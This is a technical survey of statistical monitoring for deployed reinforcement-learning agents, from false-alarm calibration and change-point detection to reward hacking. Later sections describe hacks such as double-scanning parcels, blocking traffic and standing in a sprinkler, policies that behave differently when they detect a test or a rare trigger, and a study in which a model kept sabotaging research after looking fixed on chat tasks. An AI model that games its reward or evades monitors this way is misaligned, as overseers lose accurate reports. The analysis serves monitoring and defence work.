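Martin, Satterthwaite and Barnett (2026), in *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection*, studied false alarms from daily checks of smartphone data from psychiatric patients. In simulations without a change, using a 5% level for each check gave far too many false alarms over 14 days. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error by the number of checks, was too strict and missed more real changes. They instead simulated many periods without a change, took the smallest p-value from each, and set the alarm threshold so that only 10% or 20%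 of these p-values would fall below it.

Greenberg and Mannor do something similar with recorded episodes. They draw whole episodes at random from the reference sample, which preserves the relationships between the steps within each one, and join them into a simulated deployment in which nothing changes. They then run all the monitor's checks on it and record the smallest p-value. After many such simulations, they set the threshold at the 5th percentile of the recorded p-values.

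This method works with any test statistic, so engineers can use it with W2, although Greenberg and Mannor didn't. With a single window, engineers can record the largest W2 in each simulated deployment and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those values. The reference should be much larger than the window, because the simulation leaves out the reference's sampling error. If both contain 100 episodes, the simulated noise in a success rate is about 71% of the real noise, so the threshold is too low.

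With a 5% chance of a false alarm per 50 episodes, a robot that makes 50 deliveries a day would raise a false alarm about every 20 days.

The calibration also assumes that new episodes behave like the reference when there is no fault. A policy that keeps learning breaks this assumption. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) gives an extreme example with models that adapt during use. It replayed 405 runs with no shift through two detectors that have a guarantee on the average time to a first false alarm. Both detectors raised alarms in all 405 runs, even after the threshold was raised from 1,000 to 100,000. Engineers can avoid this problem by freezing the policy between updates.

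Operators should plan their response to an alarm in advance, because a robot could injure people while they decide what to do. Greenberg and Mannor suggest manual control, retraining, diagnosis or a halt. *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025) automates the response for drones whose observations an attacker may manipulate. Its method computes the W1 distance between the drone's estimates of future reward with and without the manipulation, and favours the policy with the smallest shift. But a policy that always performs badly can also have a small shift, so such a rule needs a separate check on performance.

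### False alarms, delay and slow drift

Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real faults. Suppose a delivery returns 100, or 0 if the robot crashes, and 1% of deliveries crash under the reference policy. Engineers check each new batch of 100 deliveries. With only two possible returns, W2 is 100 times the square root of the change in the crash rate, so each threshold corresponds to a number of crashes in the batch. The last column assumes that a fault raises the crash rate to 5% at the start of a batch.

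| W2 threshold | Crashes needed in a batch | Average deliveries between false alarms | Average deliveries until the fault triggers an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 3 | 1,260 | 113 |
| 17 | 4 | 5,400 | 135 |
| 20 | 5 | 29,000 | 177 |

Raising the threshold from 14 to 20 makes false alarms 23 times rarer but delays detection by 64 deliveries on average, which means about three more crashes. Which threshold is better depends on what a crash costs and how much work each false alarm causes.

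As in training, a reference that moves with the policy hides slow drift. If returns fall by 0.7 points each week and the threshold is 2, a monitor that compares each week with the previous one never raises an alarm, while one with a fixed reference raises it in the third week. A moving reference can still detect sudden changes without reacting to seasonal ones, so engineers can run both kinds of monitor.

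### Telling harm from improvement

An alarm may mean that the robot has improved, because W2 has no sign. When each outcome is a single number, engineers can recover the direction from the quantiles. With F⁻¹ as the quantile function of the old returns and G⁻¹ as that of the new ones, squared W2 is the sum of two parts:

A = ∫₀¹ max(F⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(u), 0)² du

B = ∫₀¹ max(G⁻¹(u) − F⁻¹(u), 0)² du

A comes from the quantiles where the new policy does worse, and B from those where it does better. The adverse share is A/(A + B). Del Barrio, Cuesta-Albertos and Matrán (2017) introduced this ratio in *An optimal transportation approach for assessing almost stochastic order* to measure how far one distribution is from being at least as good as another at every quantile. The share is 0 if the new policy does no worse at any quantile and 1 if it does no better at any.

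Suppose an update changes a robot's four equally likely returns from 10, 10, 10 and 10 to 13, 13, 13 and 2. The mean rises by 0.25, so a check on the average would show a slight improvement. Three of the matched pairs differ by 3 and one by 8, so squared W2 is (9 + 9 + 9 + 64)/4 = 22.75 and W2 is about 4.77. The drop from 10 to 2 contributes 64 of the 91 in that sum, so the adverse share is about 70%.

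The adverse share doesn't measure the size of the harm. If every return falls by 0.01, the share is 1, even though the loss is negligible. If 1% of returns fall by 30 while the rest rise by 10, the share is only about 8%, although one delivery in a hundred has become much worse. When the policy hasn't changed, the share of the true distance is undefined (zero divided by zero), and its estimate depends entirely on sampling noise. An alarm should therefore use √A, which is in the same units as the returns. √A is 4 for the update with the single bad episode, 0.01 for the tiny fall and 3 for the rare large loss.

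Engineers may also want evidence that an update is almost entirely an improvement. No useful test can establish that it is at least as good at every quantile, because a policy can always be slightly worse in a tail too rare to appear in the data. Del Barrio and colleagues instead test whether the adverse share is below a chosen limit. From n old and m new returns, they compute an approximate upper confidence bound of

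estimated share + z × s × √((n + m)/(nm))

where s is an estimated standard deviation, for example from a bootstrap, and z is about 1.64 for 95% confidence. Their proof requires bounded returns without gaps, so it doesn't cover the common case where crashes and ordinary returns form separate clusters.

In one of their simulations, the old outcomes were normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the new ones were normal with mean 0.697 and standard deviation 1.5, and the true share was 0.01. The test concluded that the share was below 0.05 in about 93% of runs with 1,000 outcomes from each distribution, but in only 32% of runs with 100. When the true share was exactly 0.05, the test wrongly concluded this in 6% to 9% of runs, slightly more often than the intended 5%.

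This example also shows that a low adverse share doesn't guarantee safety. The adverse share is only 0.01, but the two quantile functions cross at about the 8% level, so the worst 8% of outcomes are worse than before. The outcome at the 1% level is about 0.47 standard deviations lower.

If each outcome combines a return with a cost, the outcomes have no single order from worst to best, so the quantile formula doesn't apply. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (2024) extends the index to outcomes with several components by defining it through couplings instead of quantiles.

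### How far the worst returns can fall

The earlier limit on the CVaR, the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes, comes from the same quantile functions. The CVaR is the integral of the quantile function from 0 to α, divided by α. Its fall after an update is therefore

(1/α) ∫₀^α (F⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(u)) du

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of this integral is at most α times the integral of the squared difference. That second integral is at most squared W2, which covers all quantiles and not only the worst ones. The average over the worst episodes can therefore change by at most

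(1/α) × √α × W2 = W2/√α

With W2 = 1 and α = 0.01, the bound is 10. An update that leaves 99% of episodes unchanged and lowers the other 1% by 10 points reaches this bound exactly, so a modest distance can come with a large loss in the tail.

Only the quantiles where the new policy does worse can lower this average, so it also falls by at most √(A/α). For the update with the single bad episode, the W2 bound on the fall for the worst quarter of episodes is 9.5. The bound using A is 8, which equals the actual fall.

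The bound is often impractical for choosing a threshold. To guarantee that the average of the worst 1% changes by no more than 2 points, W2 would have to stay below 0.2. For returns spread evenly between 0 and 100, the W2 between two batches of 10,000 episodes from an unchanged policy is typically about 0.58. Reducing that noise to 0.2 would take more than 80,000 episodes per batch. It is easier to estimate the average of the worst 1% directly.

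### Finding the cause

The most reliable way to find the cause of a shift is to run both the old and new policies in both the old and current environments. Suppose a hospital polishes its floors in the same week that an update makes its delivery robot faster. Each delivery has a return of 100, or 0 if the robot crashes. The table shows how many deliveries end in a crash.

| | Old floor | Polished floor |
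|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 0% | 0% |
| New policy | 0% | 4% |

The combined change gives a W2 of 100 × √0.04 = 20, while either change alone gives zero. The crashes happen only with both the faster policy and the polished floor, so engineers can stop them by reversing either change. Testing the update only on the old floor would not have revealed the problem.

Often the old floor no longer exists. Engineers still have the reference sample, from the old policy on the old floor, and the current outcomes of the new policy on the polished floor. If they kept the old parameters, they can also run the old policy on the polished floor, ideally alternating it with the new policy from day to day. Comparing the results with the reference sample shows how the floor affects the old policy, and comparing them with the new policy's outcomes shows how much the update matters on the current floor.

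They still wouldn't know how the new policy would have done on the old floor. If 4% of deliveries would have crashed there too, the update alone is responsible. If none would have, the crashes required both the update and the change of floor. They could estimate the new policy's crash rate on the old floor in a simulator, or by reweighting the old policy's logs if these cover the new policy's actions.

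If the old parameters are gone as well, engineers know only the total shift and can't separate its causes. Some possible causes have also received little attention. None of the studies that Wibowo and colleagues mapped tested a change in how the agent observes its surroundings or in how its policy is implemented, so they give no evidence about dirty lenses or lower numerical precision.

*DARLING* (2026) looks for environmental changes more directly, using separate detectors for the rewards and next states that follow each action in each state. If the recorded state contains everything relevant, their distributions don't depend on the policy, so an alarm suggests that the environment changed and indicates where. To collect enough data, the agent regularly interrupts its normal learning for scheduled probing. This is reasonable in a simulator, but a real robot shouldn't probe dangerous states,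 such as the edge of a stairwell.

*Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Qian, Storkey and He, 2026) gives a theoretical bound on how much of the damage the environment could have caused. It measures the value an agent loses by not choosing the best actions, then splits the gap between this loss in deployment and in training into one part due to the environment and another due to the learning algorithm. The bound on the environment's part uses the W1 distances between the old and new starting states and between the old and new dynamics. The term for the dynamics grows with the square of the episode length, and engineers can compute it only if they know the new dynamics. The bound is therefore more useful for planning a move from simulator to hospital than for explaining an unexpected alarm.

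### Experiments on detecting changes

Greenberg and Mannor tested their monitor in three simulated tasks: HalfCheetah, keeping a pendulum upright, and making a humanoid walk. They trained an agent for each task, froze its policy, and changed the environment, for example by altering gravity or increasing the penalty for motor force. Each scenario had 100 runs of 30 or 50 episodes. In runs without a change, the false alarm rate stayed close to the intended 5%.

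Their main test uses the variances and correlations of the rewards at different steps to give less weight to noisy steps, rather than simply adding up the rewards. Suppose an episode has two independent steps whose rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 100, and a fault lowers both rewards by 1. The return falls by 2 but has a standard deviation of about 100, so a test on the return needs about 2,500 times as many episodes to detect the fault as one that relies almost entirely on the first step.

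In the pendulum task, the variance at some steps was up to 100,000 times as large as at others. The weighted tests detected an increase in motor cost in every run, usually within a few episodes. A test on the mean reward missed it even when the cost had tripled. Two other standard methods also did badly: CUSUM, which accumulates deviations over time, and Hotelling's test, which checks for any change in the average rewards at different steps.

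These experiments did not test W2, but a W2 monitor on returns would probably have the same difficulty as the mean, because the return already mixes the quiet steps with the noisy ones. Engineers could instead compute W2 on the weighted sum.

The weighting can also hide a deterioration. With a longer pendulum, rewards fell at some steps but rose slightly at the most heavily weighted ones, so the basic weighted test missed the deterioration. The most robust choice was to run three tests together: the mean, Hotelling's test, and a weighted test that drops the 10% of steps with the most favourable results. This combination was never much worse than the best of the three.

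*Statistical Context Detection for Deep Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Dick, Nath and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that faces a series of tasks and uses a Wasserstein distance to detect each switch itself. The agent records its reward, its action and some internal features of its network at every step, and regularly computes the sliced Wasserstein distance between a recent batch of steps and an older one. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, then checks whether the latest distances are larger than earlier ones.

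A Bonferroni correction doesn't work because the number of checks has no limit. Dick and colleagues instead use a strict significance level of 0.001 and multiply the earlier distances by 1.1 before the test, so that small increases don't count. With a factor of 1.4, the method could no longer distinguish the other three tasks from the first.

Dick and colleagues' agent went twice through four navigation tasks that looked the same but had different rewards. It appeared to learn all four, while an agent without task detection couldn't maintain its performance on all of them. But the first agent also had separate adjustable parameters for each task, so the difference can't be attributed to the detector alone. On HalfCheetah, with changes such as wind or a faulty joint, a competing detector gave similar tasks the same label, and the agent using it earned less reward. In a grid world, Dick and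 colleagues' method recognised a third task that the agent never learned, but mistook the second task for the first. They leave the precise rates of false alarms and missed changes to future work.

They also had to distinguish changes in the policy from changes in the environment. Learning changes the data even when the task stays the same, so they turn detection off for the first 50,000 steps of each task. To check whether an old task has returned, the agent has to run the policy it used for that task, because the old data depend on both that policy and the task.

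*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Saberi Khomami and Vassileva, 2026) reports both delays and false alarms. In its experiment, one agent saw a target colour and sent messages to another, which had to move to the matching landmark. The rewarded landmark changed after 20,000 episodes of training. The paper applied a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to three versions of the returns: the raw returns, a moving average over eight episodes, and a measure of how much that average had recently varied. The table gives averages over three runs.

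| Signal | Episodes until detection | Alarms before the change | Further alarms after detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw returns | 18,424 (detected in one run of three) | 0 | 0 |
| Moving average | 104 | 298 | 286 |
| Recent variation in the average | 251 | 11 | 11 |

The moving average seems to be the fastest, but it raised an alarm about every 67 episodes before anything had changed, probably because neighbouring moving averages share most of their episodes. The next alarm would have come about as soon after any random moment, so the delay of 104 episodes is no evidence that this detector responded to the change. The recent-variation signal raised a false alarm only about every 1,900 episodes, so its delay of 251 is more convincing, though there were only three runs. The results were similar when the landmark colours changed instead.

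The method from Dick and colleagues compares recent data with slightly older data, as does the one from Saberi Khomami and Vassileva, so their results don't show whether either method would detect slow drift.

### When a simpler test does better

If engineers know which harm to look for, they can usually detect it sooner by testing for it directly. Suppose a robot's returns are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and breaking a plant pot lowers the return by 10 points. A fault raises the share of deliveries with a broken pot from 1% to 5%. The W2 distance between the returns before and after the fault is at most 10 × √0.04 = 2, while the typical noise in a window of 100 deliveries is about 4, even with a very large reference. W2 would therefore rarely reveal the fault. An alarm at five broken pots per 100 deliveries would detect it after 177 deliveries on average, with a false alarm only every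 29,000 deliveries, as for the crashes.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) uses calibration data to set a limit for a predictive model's large errors, then tests whether the share of errors above that limit has increased. The test ignores improvements and controls the chance of a false alarm over repeated checks. A delivery company could similarly test whether the share of its agent's returns below a chosen level has increased.

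A test of the mean is better than a test of the 2-Wasserstein distance for detecting small, uniform losses. With enough episodes, a test for any difference eventually responds to trivial changes, but either test can allow for a tolerance. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes an alarm that should go off only when performance has fallen by more than an acceptable amount.

W2 is more useful for changes nobody specified in advance, such as a policy that keeps its average return but becomes erratic. Greenberg and Mannor's method can calibrate several tests together, so engineers can run W2 alongside the mean and a few specific rates while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. Each extra test makes the others slightly less sensitive, and none can detect a harm that leaves the recorded outcomes unchanged.

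## Testing the measure against reward hacking and hidden changes

In reward hacking, training raises an agent's proxy reward, the measured number that stands in for what its designers want, while the intended result gets worse. Whether an outcome distance exposes this depends on what the engineers record, and they can mistake even a large distance for progress.

### How harmful updates appear in the record

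Suppose a hospital rewards a robot for every parcel it scans at a ward door. Under the reference policy, it scans ten parcels a day, and the nurses receive all ten intact. The table shows three harmful updates to this policy over four equally likely kinds of day. The last two columns use only the scans.

| Policy | Scans | Intact parcels received | W2 | Adverse share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | – | – |
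| Rushes and sometimes crashes | 14, 14, 14, 2 | 8, 8, 8, 2 | 5.3 | 57% |
| Scans parcels twice | 14, 14, 14, 14 | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 4 | 0% |
| Leaves parcels in the corridor | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 | undefined |

The rushing robot raises the average number of scans to 11, but the day with a crash shows up as a large loss. A monitor with a suitable threshold would catch that loss.

The robot that scans twice also produces a clear shift, but every quantile improves. A robot that had actually learned to carry 14 parcels a day would produce the same numbers. Engineers who ignore alarms with a low adverse share would therefore ignore this one.

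When the robot leaves parcels in the corridor, the distribution of scans doesn't change. The 2-Wasserstein distance is zero under every ground metric, because all the probability can stay in place and any metric puts an outcome at distance zero from itself. W1, KL and total variation are zero too, and running more episodes doesn't help detect the change.

If engineers record the proxy return, W2 detects any hack that changes its average, because W2 is never smaller than the change in the average. A hack that raises the average by 4 gives a distance of at least 4 from the reference policy, though it is hard to tell apart from real progress. W2 can still miss a hack that replaces a real skill without changing the proxy return. Suppose the robot first learns to carry 14 parcels, and after a later update it carries 7 and scans each one twice. Both policies record 14 scans, so the distance between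 their scan counts is zero, even though the nurses receive half as many parcels.

### A definition built on a reference policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) formally defines reward hacking. A useful definition has to exclude unreasonable proxies, such as the negative of the true reward. An agent trained on that proxy would produce terrible results, but it wouldn't have hacked a reasonable measure. The definition also needs a threshold for how bad the result must be, since a mediocre policy isn't necessarily a hacked one.

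A proxy reward counts as reasonable here if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does.

Their traffic simulation shows how a proxy can stop correlating with the true reward. A few automated cars share a road with human drivers, and the true reward is high when commutes are short. The proxy is the average speed of all the cars, which correlates with short commutes when people drive normally. An agent trained on average speed learned to keep a car stopped on the on-ramp. Highway traffic then never slowed down for merging cars, so the average speed rose, but the drivers stuck behind the stopped car could not finish their commutes.

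The experiments cover four more tasks. In a model of diabetes treatment, the proxy reward prioritizes the cost of insulin over the patient's health. In a pandemic simulator, it leaves out the political downsides of restrictions. In a small gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato appears to be watered. The last task trains a language model on the scores of a small reward model, and a larger, more robust one provides the true reward. Reward hacking occurred in all five tasks.

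The traffic, pandemic and diabetes tasks come from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), who varied the agents' capabilities, for example by giving them larger models or longer training. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In some cases, behaviour changed abruptly at a capability threshold and the true reward dropped sharply. A monitor that extrapolates from small shifts in earlier versions would give no warning of such a jump. Pan and colleagues also proposed detecting misbehaving policies as a separate task and tried several simple detectors. Their results concern detecting policy changes in general and do not show how well W2 between returns would work.

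### A guarantee, and the distance it needs

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that staying close to the reference policy limits the damage. Let G be the gain in true reward over the reference policy and G̃ the gain in proxy reward, both per step and in standard deviations of the respective reward under the reference policy. Then

G ≥ (G̃ − √((1 − r²) χ²)) / r

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures μ and μ_ref:

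χ² = Σ (μ(s, a) − μ_ref(s, a))² / μ_ref(s, a)

Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy reward has risen by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward has risen by at least half a standard deviation. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is −0.25 standard deviations, so the true reward may have fallen.

Dividing by μ_ref makes the penalty severe for states the reference policy rarely visits, where the proxy is least trustworthy because nobody checked it there. If the new policy does something the reference policy never did, χ² is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. The bound can also be too cautious. Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments where a better policy exists but the bound never rises above zero.

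The usual penalty in language-model training compares the two policies' actions instead and has no such guarantee. A counterexample in the paper has a good state, with a true reward of 1 per step, and a bad state, with a true reward of −1. The agent can move from good to bad but not back. The proxy swaps these two rewards, but it is right in enough other states to stay positively correlated with the true reward.

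With γ = 0.99, the reference policy leaves the good state with probability 0.01 per step, and the new policy leaves with probability 0.02. With r = 0.5, this small change lowers the average true reward by 0.083 and raises the proxy reward by the same amount. If γ is 0.9999, the leaving probabilities are 0.0001 and 0.0002, but the true reward still falls by about 0.083. A penalty on actions can therefore become arbitrarily small while the harm stays the same.

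The theorem covers KL, χ² and other divergences built from probability ratios. The counterexample also works against a Wasserstein penalty on actions, whatever the penalty's fixed weight. If "stay" and "leave" are at distance 1, W2 between the action distributions in the good state is 0.1 for γ = 0.99 and 0.01 for γ = 0.9999.

### What happened in training

Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the divergence between occupancy measures by training a classifier to tell one policy's visits from the other's. The classifier's output approximates the logarithm of the ratio between the two measures, and they use it to compute a penalty that they subtract from the reward. The table shows the median true reward over five runs for two of their penalties and three baselines.

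| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse caused by optimising the proxy alone. In the diabetes task, the action penalty gave no improvement over the reference policy, while the occupancy penalty achieved most of the possible improvement. A slightly lower dose at each step barely changes the actions, but over time it can take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The occupancy measure captures this change because it includes the glucose level.

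The advantage doesn't hold in every case. In the traffic task, a χ² penalty on states alone scored −2.18 thousand, worse than either action penalty. Each score in the table also uses the penalty weight that gave the best true reward, and an engineer usually can't measure the true reward. In traffic, the χ² penalty on states and actions scored −1.15 thousand with a weight of 0.00004, but about −54 thousand with a quarter of that weight, nearly as bad as no penalty.

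For the language model, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing occupancy measures, because it receives one prompt and gives one response. The model scored 16.94 with the χ² penalty and 16.81 with the KL penalty, against 16.37 for the reference policy. The difference between the penalties was clearer across runs in a separate comparison with the reference model's responses, where a judge preferred the χ²-trained model's responses 52% to 54% of the time in all five runs. With KL, the range was 12% to 54%, because one run ended in reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues expect action penalties and occupancy-measure penalties to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

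### Would W2 have worked as well?

None of these experiments used a Wasserstein distance. W2 might have done worse, because it measures how far probability moves but not how rare the destination was.

Suppose the gardening robot could make one of two changes. It could spend half its time in the sprinkler, one cell from where it normally works, instead of the 0.1% it spends there under the reference policy. Or it could improve its watering by spending 60% of its time, rather than 30%, at a tomato bed ten cells away. The table compares the robot's positions before and after each change.

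| Change | χ² | KL(new‖old) | W2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves into the sprinkler | 249 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Waters the distant bed more | 0.43 | 0.19 | 5.5 |

χ² and KL treat the hack as the larger change, and W2 treats the honest improvement as larger. The insensitivity to distance that makes KL a poor measure of lost returns is an advantage here. Engineers could choose a ground metric that puts the sprinkler far from every other cell, but they would need to know about the sprinkler first.

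*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) asks whether any penalty weight can separate a hack from an improvement. It compares three agents in each of four gridworlds: a safe one whose training has stopped, one trained on the observed reward, which hacks it, and an "oracle" trained on the true reward. For each of ten training seeds, the test looks for a weight λ that ranks the oracle above both of the others by

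observed return − λ × distance from the safe policy

In many cases no such weight exists. Any λ large enough to make the hack unattractive also rules out the oracle's improvements.

A little algebra shows when this happens. Let the oracle gain a in observed return over the safe policy, at distance D_O, and let the hack gain a larger amount b, at distance D_H. The oracle beats the safe policy if λ < a/D_O. It beats the hack if λ(D_H − D_O) > b − a. Both can hold only if

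a/D_O > b/D_H

so the improvement has to earn more observed reward per unit of distance than the hack does. This applies to any distance, including W2. If the distant tomato bed adds 3 points to the observed return and the sprinkler adds 5, the improvement earns 0.55 points per unit of W2 and the hack about 7. No weight on W2 works. With χ² the figures are about 7 and 0.02, so a wide range of weights works.

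W2 does support a guarantee of its own, under a different assumption. Call the proxy reward minus the true reward the error, and suppose it changes by at most L per unit of distance between state-action pairs. With both rewards averaged per step, the earlier bound for occupancy measures then gives

gain in true reward ≥ gain in proxy reward − L × W1(μ, μ_ref)

W2 can replace W1 in the bound because it is never smaller. If the proxy reward rises by 0.5, L is 2 and W2 is 0.1, the true reward rises by at least 0.3. Unlike the χ² bound, this bound still holds when the new policy visits states the old one never reached. But reward hacking often occurs where the proxy's error changes abruptly. One step into the sprinkler takes the agent from a state where the proxy reward is accurate to one where it is badly wrong, so L is large and the guarantee is weak.

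The Wasserstein penalty for language models described earlier, from *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), applies to actions, so any success it has provides little evidence about distances between outcomes.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) handles the unknown true reward differently, by training for the worst case among all true rewards that have the assumed correlation with the proxy. The resulting objective closely resembles that of Laidlaw and colleagues, and also penalises movement away from the reference policy's occupancy measure.

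Two other methods try to prevent reward hacking without holding the policy close to a reference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a KL penalty also limits how much the policy can learn, and instead steers training towards regions where the proxy stays accurate. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model that avoids overestimating unfamiliar responses. Adding a KL penalty made the policy perform much better with an ordinary reward model, but worse with the pessimistic one. A large distance from the reference policy therefore does not by itself indicate harm, and a monitor calibrated on agents trained with an ordinary reward model might raise many false alarms about agents trained with a pessimistic one.

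### Agents that change their own inputs

A learner can also improve its score by changing the data it receives. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes. A news recommender that predicts clicks can become more accurate by learning its readers' tastes or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict. The shift isn't always bad, since a good collision warning also changes the data by preventing the collisions it predicts.

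Krueger and colleagues built two simple tests, in which a learner passes if it ignores an opportunity to influence its future inputs. In the prediction test, the learner predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so a learner that doesn't influence them does best by predicting zero for each. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of the numbers makes the other exactly zero at the next step.

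If both numbers have variance 1, honest predictions give an average total squared error of 2. Always predicting just over 0.5 for one number adds 0.25 to its error but removes all the error on the other, which the learner has fixed at zero, so the total falls to 1.25. The W2 distance between the errors before and after would be at least 0.75, and the change would look almost entirely like an improvement. For the values of the fixed number, the W2 distance would be 1, because their standard deviation falls from 1 to 0. Their mean stays at zero, so a check on the mean would miss the change.

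In the other test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating costs half a point now and adds one point to the reward at the next step. Constant cooperation earns 0 per step, and constant defection earns −½. But the designers tell the agent to consider only the present reward, so it should defect. Cooperation stands for any investment the agent makes in changing its own future situation.

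Agents trained the ordinary way passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Agents trained this way often failed, especially in large populations. The reward had not changed, and each learner was still trained only on immediate reward, but the selection step favoured learners that had improved their own circumstances.

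Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed in three of five runs without any such selection, cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. It failed because the agent's past and current actions were correlated in the data. If past cooperation and past defection were equally common, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −½. But an agent that mostly repeats itself usually defects after defecting, which earns −½, and cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, so cooperating looks at least as good as defecting.

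Over 100 steps, a switch from constant defection to constant cooperation raises the return by 50. W2 would be 50 with an adverse share of zero, and the returns would not show that the agent had started doing what its designers wanted to avoid. To detect this, the designers would have to record the agent's actions and know that cooperation was the warning sign.

The recommendation experiment uses a simulated news service. At each step a user arrives, the system puts one type of article at the top, and the user clicks on something. When a user sees an article, that type of user becomes more interested in its topic. Users become more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interests them. Krueger and colleagues compared ordinary training with population-based training in 20 pairs of runs.

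The population-based recommenders became accurate faster than those with ordinary training, and their users' interests moved faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, and after a few hundred steps a single type of user usually dominated. Population-based training caused more shift than ordinary training only at accuracies above 60%. Below that, it caused less shift at the same accuracy.

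Krueger and colleagues measured the change in the mix of users by KL divergence and the change in interests by cosine distance, so their work doesn't test W2 either. If the outcome were accuracy, W2 would measure an improvement. If the outcome were the user's type, with a distance of 1 between any two different types, a fall from ten equally common types to one would give a W2 of √0.9, or about 0.95, close to the maximum of 1.

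Even then, the distance wouldn't show why the users had changed. In this simulation they also change under ordinary training, because every recommendation affects them. To measure the effect of the training method, engineers have to compare the two recommenders' users after equally long runs, rather than compare either group with the original users.

When the old and new policies are run in the same environment, as is usually advised, the tests have to last as long as the feedback takes to build up. If every test starts with fresh users and lasts 20 steps, both policies are tested on almost the same users, and the slow change in the user base never appears.

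Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to another copy of the environment at every step. A learner that improves its surroundings then leaves the benefit to the next one. Context swapping reduced failures in the simple tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and selection at every step. It didn't work well in the recommendation experiment.

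### Behaviour that depends on the conditions

A policy may behave well in almost all situations but differently under one rare condition, such as a certain phrase in its instructions or a certain date. Deliberate tampering or an accident of training could cause this. If the condition never occurs in the test, the old and new outcome distributions there can be identical, which makes W2 zero. If the condition occurs in one in a million deployed episodes and lowers the score by 1,000 points each time, W2 in deployment is at most 1, by the earlier formula for rare events.

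The earlier 3/n rule assumes that test episodes come from the same conditions as deployment. This assumption fails when a policy responds to signs that it is being tested, so even a million clean episodes in a recognisable simulator would not bound the rate of bad episodes outside it.

In Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking in language model training, a model's behaviour varied with the setting. According to thezvi's blog post *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, the researchers tried to correct a misaligned model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer. The model learned to behave well on chat-like queries but remained misaligned in more complex scenarios and continued to sabotage research.

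An outcome distance computed from chat queries might therefore have made the model look normal again. The study didn't test this, but it shows why a small distance is evidence only about the kinds of task on which it was measured. Thezvi worries that RLHF makes the problem worse by disguising it.

The researchers also removed examples of reward hacking from the training data, but enough other evidence remained to produce the same effects. Making sure the training environments offered no workable hacks did help.

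The measured shift also depends on how evaluators score cheating. Suppose an old model completes half of its test tasks honestly, and a new one completes half honestly and another 30% by cheating. With success as 1 and failure as 0, W2 between their score distributions is √0.3, or about 0.55, if cheating counts as success, and zero if it counts as failure. Evaluators have to choose the scoring rule before they compare the models, and they should record cheating separately.

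### What the repairs require

These failures come largely from poor records and tests, which engineers can improve by adding independent cost channels, auditing episodes, and varying the test conditions. But each repair has its own demanding requirements.

A cost channel has to measure the harm, and the agent must not be able to influence the measurement except by causing less harm. For example, nurses could confirm every parcel they receive. In the earlier example, the distance between the daily counts of intact parcels is 3 for double scanning and 5 for the corridor, and both have an adverse share of 100%. But if the nurses confirm parcels on a screen that the robot also controls, the robot might learn to confirm parcels itself.

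Using the channel in training weakens it as a check, because the agent then has a reason to exploit any gap between the channel and the harm. Laidlaw and colleagues make a similar point about training under constraints, where the difficulty shifts from writing a good reward to writing good constraints. Engineers can keep at least one channel out of both training and the choice between candidate policies. If they discard every version that looks bad on that channel, they select for versions that look good on it, even if the harm remains.

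Auditors review whole episodes, so they can catch harms that no sensor measures, provided they recognise them. Suppose 2% of episodes contain a hack and an auditor recognises 80% of those hacks. Each randomly chosen episode has a 1.6% chance of exposing the hack, so the auditor needs to review about 190 episodes for a 95% chance of finding it. An auditor who recognises only 20% needs to review about 750.

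The agent must not be able to tell which episodes people will inspect, so it is safer to record all of them and choose afterwards. Some audits should also cover episodes at the quantiles that improved most, where double scanning would be easy to spot. Engineers who inspected only the worst days would see a robot working slowly but otherwise normally.

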